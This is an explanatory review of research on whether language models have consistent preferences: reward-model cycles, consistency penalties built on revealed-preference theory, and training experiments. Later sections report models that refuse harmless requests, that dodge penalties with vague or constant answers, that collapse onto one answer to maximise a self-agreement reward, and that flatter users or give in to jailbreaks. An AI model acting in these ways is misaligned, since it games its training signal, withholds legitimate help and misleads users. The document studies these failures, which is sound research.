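Ajayi and colleagues argue against noise as the explanation because it would affect all topics equally. With reasoning on, 89% of curves passed on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom and 43% on religion. They suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training data. However, these figures come from four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a single odd ladder could account for much of the difference. Noise could also affect some topics more than others, because it changes close decisions more often than easy ones, and contested topics probably have more close decisions.

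Noise does not explain everything. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle of athlete, executive and old woman is hard to get from a single ranking, and the excess shortfalls persist when the wording and order stay the same. For some models and tasks, several rankings predict new choices better than one. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. Such evidence could come from showing, for instance, that the ranking that puts doctors and executives first when someone must be saved from the car also predicts choices in favour of high-status people in questions about housing or medical care.

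Models' choices follow some pattern, so the claim that models have no stable values is too strong if it means that there is none. In the ladder experiment, a simple formula based on the step and the comparison statement scored 92% at predicting unseen choices, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. It scored only 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. Davidson thought that an agent has preferences only if most of them fit together, and most of these models' choices do.

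But a pattern in the choices may not come from values. A program that reproduced common opinions would also choose a better generator over a worse one, and its choices would become erratic where opinions differ. Ajayi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. It is compatible with the idea of several rankings, since the opinions in the training data come from people with different values. The important question is whether a model applies one ranking to a whole series of questions or draws on a different opinion each time.

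Researchers could test this by asking the questions within a single conversation. Chawla and colleagues' model assumes a newly drawn ranking for each comparison. If a language model's first answer protects a doctor over a child, and the value system behind that answer persists, its later answers should also protect people with high status. If the first answer was noise, the later ones shouldn't depend on it.

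A language model's answers within a conversation may agree because the model reads its earlier answers and continues in the same style. To control for this, researchers could replace the first answer in some conversations with a randomly chosen one. If later answers agreed with the replacement as closely as they did with the model's own first answer, the agreement would come from the text of the conversation rather than from a value system that produced the first answer.

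## How would a training penalty for inconsistency work?

Developers could deal with inconsistency at two points in training. The first is when a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, which may contain cycles. A standard reward model can't represent a cycle, so it doesn't reproduce any that exist in the human data. The second is when the language model makes its own choices, which may also contain cycles. Nothing similar constrains these choices, and the recent proposals would penalise inconsistency in them.

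### How reward models rule out cycles

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Because each answer gets a single score, the resulting preferences are always transitive. If answer A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, even if people preferred C to A.

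The formula also fixes how strong the third preference must be. Write $s(A, B)$ for the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A to B. In the Bradley-Terry model this is just the difference between the two scores, so

$$s(A, C) = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) = s(A, B) + s(B, C)$$

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

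People with consistent preferences can together produce data that break this rule. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the example of a population split equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. As in Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury, two-thirds majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle.

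Suppose we fit a Bradley-Terry model to the raters' comparisons. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. The best-fitting scores are therefore equal, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of beating either rival. A developer who saw only the scores would think that the raters had no preferences, although each of them had a definite ranking.

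A different formula for turning scores into probabilities wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues require only that the answer a majority prefers gets a higher score than the alternative. They prove that, if there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because some three of the answers in any longer cycle also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D do.

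With only three answers, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produce one. But if at least three raters rank $n$ answers at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches certainty as $n$ grows. The result also holds when raters tend to favour some answers, provided that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another.

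Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but the failure may be small. Three raters who rank at random produce a cycle in one in 18 sets of three answers, so we should expect about 63 cycles among the 1,140 such sets that twenty answers contain. Real raters agree more than random ones, at least about which answers are bad, so they should produce fewer cycles.

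### Reward models that allow cycles

One way to represent cyclic preferences is to train a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can make any prediction about any pair, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs only 100 scores. The prediction may also depend on which answer comes first.

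Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, answer $i$ gets two coordinates, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which we can picture as an arrow on a page. The log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i, j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so their order can't affect the verdict. Answer $i$ beats answer $j$ when $j$'s arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$'s. Three arrows of length 1, a third of a turn apart, therefore form a cycle in which each answer beats the next about 70% of the time. Slightly shorter arrows give exactly two thirds, as in the example.

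The formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model's $r_i - r_j$ if every answer's first coordinate is its score and its second is 1. All the arrows then point into the upper half of the page, so they can't go all the way round to form a cycle of preferences. With enough pairs of coordinates, the general model can represent any pattern of preferences among a given number of answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four data sets they had built to be cyclic. In one, the more honest answer beat the more truthful one, the more truthful beat the more helpful, and the more helpful beat the more honest. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. They compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is a little unfair because a ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle.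 If each comparison was equally common, the best possible Bradley-Terry score was about 67%.

It is less clear that allowing cycles helps with ordinary data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The extra coordinates might help for reasons unrelated to cycles. Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with each kind of reward model. Those trained with the new kind had a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, but their answers were longer. After a correction for length, they did worse than the others in the final round of all four comparisons.

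#### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A model of this kind can fail when people's preferences among three decent answers form a cycle but everyone prefers a fourth. In the two-coordinate version, the fourth arrow beats the other three only if they all lie within half a turn of it on the same side, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding coordinates lets the model represent such cases, but that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle it cannot represent alongside a clear winner.

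They therefore add an ordinary score to the arrows:

$$s(i, j) = (r_i - r_j) + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ contains the coordinates of answer $i$, and $W$ is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when the answers swap places. The first term represents a ranking and the second a cycle. A good fourth answer can now win because of its score, however the other three compare with one another.

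To see how the division works, suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. Averaging each answer's lead over all three answers, with its lead over itself counted as 0, gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1.

| Comparison | Actual log-odds | Explained by the scores | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

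The last column is a pure cycle, although the majority preferences are transitive. Huang and colleagues report that their model beats both its predecessors on a newer version of RewardBench, with a gain of about 1.2% for one base model.

#### Training on cyclic preferences

If people's preferences contain a cycle, there may be no best answer for the language model to learn. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind that Liu and colleagues analyse, treats training as a game between two language models. Each tries to produce the answer that people prefer:

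$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\pi$ is one model's probabilities of giving each answer, and $\pi'$ is its opponent's. In the three-way example, a model that always gave answer A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always gave C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution mixes answers whenever no single answer beats all the others. They welcome the mixing because it preserves minority preferences.

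This turns disagreement among people into variation in the model's answers. Someone who asks the same question three times may get three different replies. That seems fine for poems, but not for advice on whether to accept a partnership.

### Scoring sets of answers together

A transitive reward model doesn't make the language model's choices transitive. If a language model's recommendations repeat the lawyer's cycle, each one comes with a sensible reason, so the reward model may give all three high scores. Detecting the cycle requires a training objective that scores the answers together.

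*Position*, which Itamar Pres and colleagues first released in March 2026, gives a general way to do this. Its basic tool is a consistency function, $\phi$, that takes several questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with the model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and returns one score. In the simplest version,

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1$$

$R$ is a relation among the questions, and $S$ is the corresponding relation that should hold among the answers. The expression $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So $\phi$ is −1 when the questions are related by $R$ but the answers violate $S$, and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to make the average of $\phi$ as high as possible.

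Some relations require a model's answers to stay the same. One user may ask the model to confirm that the flavouring MSG is safe, and another may ask it to confirm that MSG is harmful. If the model agrees with both, each reply may please the user who gets it, but the pair scores −1. Other relations require answers to differ in a particular way. For example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should reject statements that contradict this.

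Preference cycles fit the same scheme. $R$ holds if three questions cover the three pairs of jobs, and $S$ holds if the answers contain no cycle. The average score, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, is then minus the model's rate of cycles. A model that follows one ranking unreliably can therefore improve its score just by following it more steadily. A model that is indifferent among the jobs and picks at random each time averages −0.25, although its preferences are coherent. A fairer penalty would let the model answer that two jobs are equal, or that it can't rank them.

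Models that mix answers by design pose a similar problem. If a model gives each of three answers a third of the time, two replies to the same question match only a third of the time. A $\phi$ that required matching replies would give it an average score of −2/3. To train a model to mix answers while also penalising inconsistency, developers would have to compare the model's probabilities under each wording instead of single replies.

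#### Three ways to use the score

*Position* describes three ways of adding $\phi$ to training. In each, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the ordinary objective, where higher is better, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The August 2026 version adds that developers should keep the ordinary objective, because otherwise a model could satisfy $\phi$ in trivial ways.

The strictest option is a hard constraint:

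$$\max_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi] = 0$$

Since $\phi$ is never positive here, an average of 0 means that the model never gives inconsistent answers. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, because it adjusts the model in small steps and the constraint is either met or not. Developers can instead enforce it when the model is in use, by discarding inconsistent sets of answers and sampling new ones. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

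A soft constraint adds the score to the objective with a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\theta} \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]\right]$$

This is the simplest form of the consistency penalty. Suppose one version of a model scores −1.00 on the ordinary objective and is inconsistent 20% of the time, while another scores −1.05 and is inconsistent 5% of the time. The second is better overall only if the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is above one third, because its score is 0.05 lower and its inconsistency rate is 0.15 lower. Developers can train on the penalised objective with reinforcement learning, treating $\phi$ as a reward that all the answers in a set share.

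The remaining option, posterior regularisation, moves the model towards the nearest consistent pattern of answers. Let $Q$ be the set of probability distributions over answers whose average $\phi$ is at least 0. Then training solves

$$\max_{\theta} \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\theta})\right]$$

where $p_{\theta}$ is the model's current distribution and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from it. *Position* prints a plus sign before the last term, which would reward the model for being far from consistency, but its appendix describes training that reduces the distance.

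Researchers usually approximate this by having the model answer many sets of questions, then training it on the sets whose answers are consistent. Suppose a model chooses partnership over free evenings 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Both answers favour partnership in 32% of cases and free evenings in 12%, so they agree 44% of the time. Of the pairs kept for training, 73% favour partnership. If the model learns this pattern perfectly and developers repeat the procedure, its choices change as follows.

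| Rounds of training | Partnership, wording 1 | Partnership, wording 2 | Answers agree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The model ends up choosing partnership nearly every time, although nobody gave a reason why partnership is better. At first, it chose partnership under one wording slightly more often than it chose evenings under the other, and the filter amplified the difference.

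The arrow in the definition of $\phi$ works like a wide-scope requirement of rationality. It rules out combining two answers but doesn't determine which one to change. For factual questions, the ordinary objective may settle this because one answer fits the training data better. For preferences there may be no such data, in which case the model's initial leaning determines which answer changes.

The same freedom exists when $\phi$ compares a model's behaviour with its description of itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a model whose stated rule for refusing requests fails to predict its behaviour. Training can fix the mismatch by changing the behaviour or by relaxing the rule.

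#### Who decides what is consistent?

A simple program can check three choices for a cycle. For open-ended answers, *Position* suggests using a language model as the judge, arguing that recognising an inconsistency is easier than producing consistent answers. But language models that compare long answers sometimes produce cycles themselves, so the judge may penalise the wrong things.

Developers also have to decide which questions are related. *Position* treats it as a fault if a model's factual answers depend on what the user believes, but allows answers to vary with values that users have chosen to declare. In both cases the model's answers depend on the user, so $\phi$ can distinguish the cases only if someone writes the distinction into $R$.

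### Andrews's use of representation theorems

*Position* leaves the choice of $\phi$ open. Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes taking it from decision theory. A representation theorem states that an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, explains that behaviour. Andrews would penalise a model according to how far it breaks the axioms.

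By the theorem, any agent with a suitable objective satisfies the axioms, so the penalty never falls on a model whose choices some utility function explains. Conversely, satisfying the axioms is enough for such a function to exist, so a model whose penalty is zero can't have some other inconsistency of the same kind in those choices. Most checks don't provide this second guarantee. For instance, if developers only checked that a model gives the same verdict when two jobs appear in the opposite order, the lawyer's cycle would pass, since she could give the same three answers in either order.

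Developers also don't have to specify which utility function the model should have. They don't need human ratings or correct answers, only the model's responses to problems that a program can generate. In the abstract of the February 2026 version of his paper, Andrews called representation theorems a "natural foundation" for such penalties. By August he had changed this to "potentially useful foundation" and gave equal weight to using the theorems only to evaluate models.

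Many classic theorems assume that we know an agent's preferences among every conceivable option. Andrews therefore relies on results that economists developed for finite sets of choices, in order to study what people buy.

#### A worked example with budgets

Suppose we ask a model to spend 10 on rice and beans. In the first question rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and in the second the prices are reversed. The table lists rice first in each bundle.

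| Prices | Model's choice | Cost of the choice | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In the first question, the model could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the other 2 on more food. It bought (2, 4) instead, so it seems to prefer (2, 4). But in the second question it bought (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) with 2 to spare. If more food is always better, these choices contradict each other.

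Economists call the general rule the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A choice reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle that was affordable at the time. The axiom requires that if a chain of these preferences leads from bundle $x$ to bundle $y$, then $x$ cost at least the whole budget when the agent chose $y$. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous utility function, on which more is better, explains all of them.

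The choices satisfy the axiom exactly when we can find a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each question $t$ such that, for every pair of questions,

$$u_s - u_t \leq \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $p_t$ stands for the prices and $x_t$ for the chosen bundle, so the right-hand side is $\lambda_t$ times the extra cost of the other bundle. We can think of $u_t$ as the utility of the bundle and $\lambda_t$ as the value of a little more money. In the example, both bundles cost 2 less than the one chosen, so the inequalities are

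$$u_2 - u_1 \leq -2\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \leq -2\lambda_2$$

Adding them gives $0 \leq -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive. No utility function explains the two choices.

If the model had bought (2, 6) in the second question, there would be no contradiction, because that bundle would have cost 14 in the first. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the inequalities require only that $u_2$ exceed $u_1$ by between 2 and 4. Many utility functions meet this condition, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

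A penalty also needs to measure how bad a violation is. For this, Andrews uses another idea of Afriat's, the critical cost efficiency index. We work out which other bundles the agent could have afforded with only a fraction $e$ of its budget. As $e$ falls, the agent's choices reveal fewer preferences, and eventually the contradictions disappear. The index is the highest $e$ at which there are no contradictions (strictly, the limit of such values), and the penalty is 1 minus the index.

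In the example, a bundle that cost 8 counts as cheaper than the budget as long as $10e$ is more than 8. The contradiction therefore lasts until $e$ falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

#### How the penalty changes during training

Suppose training gradually changes the model's first choice while the second stays at (4, 2). The table shows what happens as the model buys more rice when rice is cheap.

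| First choice | Its cost at the second prices | Index | Penalty | Consistent? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| (2, 4) | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| (3, 3.5) | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| (3⅓, 3⅓) | 10 | 1 | 0 | No |
| (4, 3) | 11 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The first change reduces the penalty from 0.2 to 0.05, although the contradiction remains. Training can use that difference, whereas a test with only two outcomes, "consistent" and "inconsistent", would give the first two rows the same result.

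The third row shows a flaw in the penalty. The first bundle now costs exactly 10 at the second prices, so the choices still break the axiom, but the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if a program draws the prices at random from a continuous range, independently for each question, and the model spends its whole budget. His proof also assumes that each choice depends only on that question's prices and income, which is reasonable if each question is asked in a separate conversation, but not if the model can read its earlier answers.

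Other measures detect the tie, such as the amount an exploiter could extract with a money pump. But these measures can jump when a choice changes very slightly, which makes them awkward to train on.

The index also depends only on the worst contradiction in a batch. If one pair of choices has an index of 0.8 and ten other pairs have 0.9, the penalty is 0.2, and fixing the ten milder contradictions would not change it. Developers could use smaller batches so that the milder contradictions determine some of the penalties.

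Andrews presents his penalties as instances of the *Position* framework. Setting $\phi$ equal to the index minus 1 gives

$$\max_{\theta} \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[1 - \text{index}]\right]$$

The standard is hard for people to meet. In *GARP-EFM* (2026), Aguiar and Kashaev examine an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets, and only 20 satisfied the axiom throughout. Aguiar and Kashaev use the axiom differently from Andrews. They generate artificial choices at random, keep only those consistent with the earlier ones, and train a forecasting model on the results, without using a penalty.

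#### Beliefs and gambles

For beliefs, Andrews uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bettor who stakes half a unit against each is sure to gain 0.05. For choice under uncertainty, the model divides a budget among assets that pay out in different circumstances, such as a wet or a dry summer. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the conditions under which all the model's choices could be those of an agent that doesn't seek risk and has a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. Andrews again measures how far the conditions have to be relaxed before the choices satisfy them, and this penalty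 is zero only if no relaxation is needed. He knows of no study that has run this test on language models.

### Roles and axioms

Andrews advises testing consistency only within a role, and this matters more once the test becomes a penalty. If a model plays both a cautious pensioner and a reckless trader, a penalty across roles would train it to play one of them badly. But he wants inconsistency caused by rewording a problem within a role to count, so a batch should include several descriptions of the same problem.

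This does not address inconsistency between roles. Someone who wanted to exploit a model could ask it to play the pensioner when he sells and the trader when he buys. It is also often unclear whether a change to a prompt alters only the wording or also the role. If a user mentions that she is nervous about money, she may be asking for a cautious adviser or just making conversation.

The choice of axioms also determines which behaviour the penalty discourages. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities explains this preference, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn. Andrews's penalty for choice under uncertainty would therefore discourage the preference, although he notes that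 some people may want an AI system to be wary of unknown odds. Weaker axioms allow this caution, and economists have developed tests of them for finite data.

The budget penalty also applies to some agents with incomplete preferences. The model in the example spent 20% of its budget on rice in the first question and 80% in the second. Suppose rice and beans serve different values, and both ways of weighing them are reasonable. A model that weighed them one way in the first question and the other way in the second would get a penalty of 0.2, although each choice was permissible. Andrews acknowledges that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute whether such standards suit language models.

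A zero penalty also doesn't prove that a model has a stable utility function. The theorem applies only to the set of choices tested, and the model's next answer could contradict them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and recommends treating them only as diagnostics. It adds that the theory was designed for an agent facing explicit budgets, so researchers who test a language model have to treat a prompt as a budget and a piece of text as a purchase.

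Andrews reports no training experiment. He proves what follows if a model's penalty reaches zero, but not whether training can reduce it to zero or what else in the model would change in the process.

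## Does training for consistency change a model's aims or only its answers?

A model can avoid a consistency penalty without its aims becoming any more consistent. Suppose the lawyer who gave opposite answers to the recruiter and her husband wants to stop contradicting herself. She could work out how much her evenings matter to her and answer both questions accordingly. Or she could memorise one reply, give it whenever anyone mentions the promotion, and keep making career decisions as erratically as before. Memorising a reply would give her only surface consistency, meaning that the answers people check would agree but whatever produces her behaviour elsewhere would remain inconsistent.

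When we talk about a language model's aims, we are describing its behaviour, so the practical question is whether training changes that behaviour everywhere or only in the situations that developers score. Several research groups have trained models for some kind of consistency, but mostly in how they answer questions or judge text, and the results may not carry over to preferences.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

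Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained five Google models to ignore two kinds of cue. One was a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Sycophantic models go along with such remarks. The other was a jailbreak, text wrapped around a harmful request to get a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. For example, the text may ask the model to play a genius who never turns down a question.

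The researchers paired each clean prompt with a version that contained the cue. In one method, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. Nobody has to write the target answers, because the model produces them.

The other method uses no answers. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, and this method trains the model to make them similar for the two prompts. It minimises the average of

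$$\left\| h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ lists the activations for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $h^0_{t,l}$ lists those of the model before this training. The comparison covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

The table gives results for the two largest models, in per cent.

| Model and test | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
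|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B: avoids the user's wrong answer | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B: gives in to jailbreaks | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: gives in to jailbreaks | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

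Training on answers almost eliminated successful jailbreaks of Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The choice of training examples, rather than consistency itself, may have caused this. The examples were all harmful requests that the model had refused when they were asked without a jailbreak, so it may have learned to refuse more. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help.

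The models did more than memorise their training prompts. The sycophancy test used a different collection of questions from the training, and some of the test jailbreaks were new. But the cue in the sycophancy test was always a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, so we don't know whether the model would still flatter a user about their poem.

Irpan and colleagues also studied how the two methods changed one of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B. Both methods raised its resistance to sycophancy from 62% to between 73% and 74%, but they did so through different changes inside the model. Training on answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training on activations hardly made the model more likely to produce the target answers word for word.

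This result means that we can't infer consistency inside a model from consistency in its answers. But it doesn't prove that training on answers is superficial. A model might register the user's suggestion and set it aside, just as a doctor might hear a patient's mistaken theory and reject it. That doctor thinks differently from one who never heard the theory, although both make the same diagnosis.

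Both methods also treat the response to the clean prompt as the standard. If a model behaves badly without any cue, training will teach it to behave badly with one too, and Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make it consistently unsafe. They avoided this by keeping only the harmful requests that the model refused without the cue.

### Training a model's judgements to agree

An experiment closer to preferences concerns "self-rewarding" models, which write several answers to a question, judge which is better, and then train on their own verdicts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out that such a model has two ways of ranking a pair of answers. One is the verdict it gives when a prompt asks it to act as a judge. The other is implicit in how training has changed what it writes. If $\pi$ is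 the current probability of an answer and $\pi_0$ its probability under a reference model, the implicit preference for answer 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}, \qquad d = \ln\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi_0(1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(2)}{\pi_0(2)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the experiment, a model that has become 20 times as likely to write answer 1 and half as likely to write answer 2 has an implicit preference of 59% for answer 1. The comparison is roughly between the answer the model rates as better and the answer it has become more likely to write.

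In a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, about as often as two coin tosses would. Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for disagreement and trained the model only on pairs where the two rankings agreed.

They measured how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. This win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. It stayed at about 10.7% with ordinary self-rewarding training, and rose from 10.2% to 15.9% when a separate reward model supplied the verdicts.

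The penalty accounts for only part of the gain in win rate. In the last round, the full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%, while the same round without the penalty raised it to 22.7%. The penalty's total contribution could be larger than this 2.2-point difference, because the model had already been trained with the penalty for two rounds.

The two rankings also came to agree much more often, including on new pairs of answers. On a standard test of reward models, verdicts were more accurate when the rankings agreed than when either was used alone. Some of that accuracy probably comes from easy pairs, on which any two competent judges would agree.

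The experiment shows that training can bring a model's stated judgements closer to what it tends to write, at least when it judges the quality of answers to ordinary requests. It didn't test whether a model that judges free evenings better than partnership would also choose them when acting for a user.

Consistency can also improve without a penalty. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events, using the actual outcomes, and its forecasts became more consistent although the training didn't aim at this. This happened because accurate forecasts must also be nearly consistent. The true probabilities of rain and of no rain add up to 1, so if a model's forecasts for each are within 0.05 of the truth, their sum must be within 0.1 of 1. But the lawyer's choice between jobs has no outcome that could correct a model's preferences in the same way.

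### Answers that can't contradict each other

*Position* warns that a model under a consistency penalty may become overly cautious. The easiest way for it to avoid contradicting itself is to say nothing definite. For example, if it replied "It depends on what you value" whenever someone asked it to compare two jobs, its preferences would never form a cycle.

A decisive model can also avoid the penalty while giving useless advice. Suppose it always recommends the job that comes first in the alphabet. It will prefer the big firm to both the government office and the small firm, and the government office to the small firm. This ranking is complete and transitive, and doesn't depend on the order in which the options are presented. Andrews's budget test would likewise give no penalty to a model that always spent half its money on rice and half on beans, even if the user were allergic to beans,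 because some utility function explains that pattern.

A model could make its two rankings agree perfectly by giving each answer a probability of 50%, both as judge and implicitly, but the rankings would then be worthless. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues added a term that rewards confident verdicts, and applied the penalty only to pairs where at least one ranking gave an answer a probability above 70%. This exempts close calls, which is reasonable because some answers are equally good.

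Keeping the ordinary training objective alongside the penalty should help most on questions where vague or constant answers score worse on that objective. This will not help much if raters are happy with "It depends". *Position* also suggests applying the penalty after other training, with a limit on how far the model may drift.

#### A collapse during training

Models learn to give the same answer to every problem when nothing else in training stops them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics without telling it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

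Training for consistency worked very well at first. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model's best score on new problems was roughly double its original score, and about the same as when it was trained on correct answers. With the third set, which contained 17,398 problems, the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the final performance it achieved when trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy collapsed.

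The reward jumped at the moment of collapse. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with its own majority answer, so it earns the highest possible reward. Training for longer on one of the other sets of problems led to a similar collapse. The objective's small penalty for drifting away from the original model evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent this.

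Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. When training for consistent preferences, developers could instead use obvious choices, such as a working generator over a broken one. If the model began to get these wrong, training would be making its preferences more consistent but less sensible.

Another remedy is to reward agreement across rephrasings of a question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of three Qwen models trained on mathematical problems fell sharply with majority voting, but stayed stable when the method also used rephrased problems. A model that gave the same answer to every question would still be rewarded for agreement, so rephrasing probably makes the collapse harder to reach without removing the incentive for it.

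### Entrenching the majority answer

A model can also become consistent by repeating whatever it already says most often. Suppose it gives one wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various others the rest. The wrong answer will usually win a majority vote, and each win makes it more likely in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

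The same process explains the early gains. If the right answer starts at 40% and the most common wrong one at 35%, the model usually ends up giving the right one every time. Majority voting therefore helps a model that already gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, though it adds no information about which answer is right.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable to majority voting and tries to explain when it can replace checking against correct answers. But it describes the conditions for such training to work as unsettled, and lists reinforcement of a model's own preferences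 among the reported failures.

Success seems to depend heavily on what the model learned earlier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models under several kinds of imperfect training signal, including rewards that the models generated themselves. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but not on problems about graphs. Llama models did poorly in all three subjects, though one did better after further training on mathematical texts and worked examples of reasoning.

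Training for consistency may change a model's preferences as well as its answers. Filtering for consistent answers could turn a slight leaning towards partnership into a near-certain choice in every situation, and the model's aim would then have changed. An entrenched preference like this could be harder to notice than an inconsistent one, because the model no longer gives the conflicting answers that would have revealed a weak preference.

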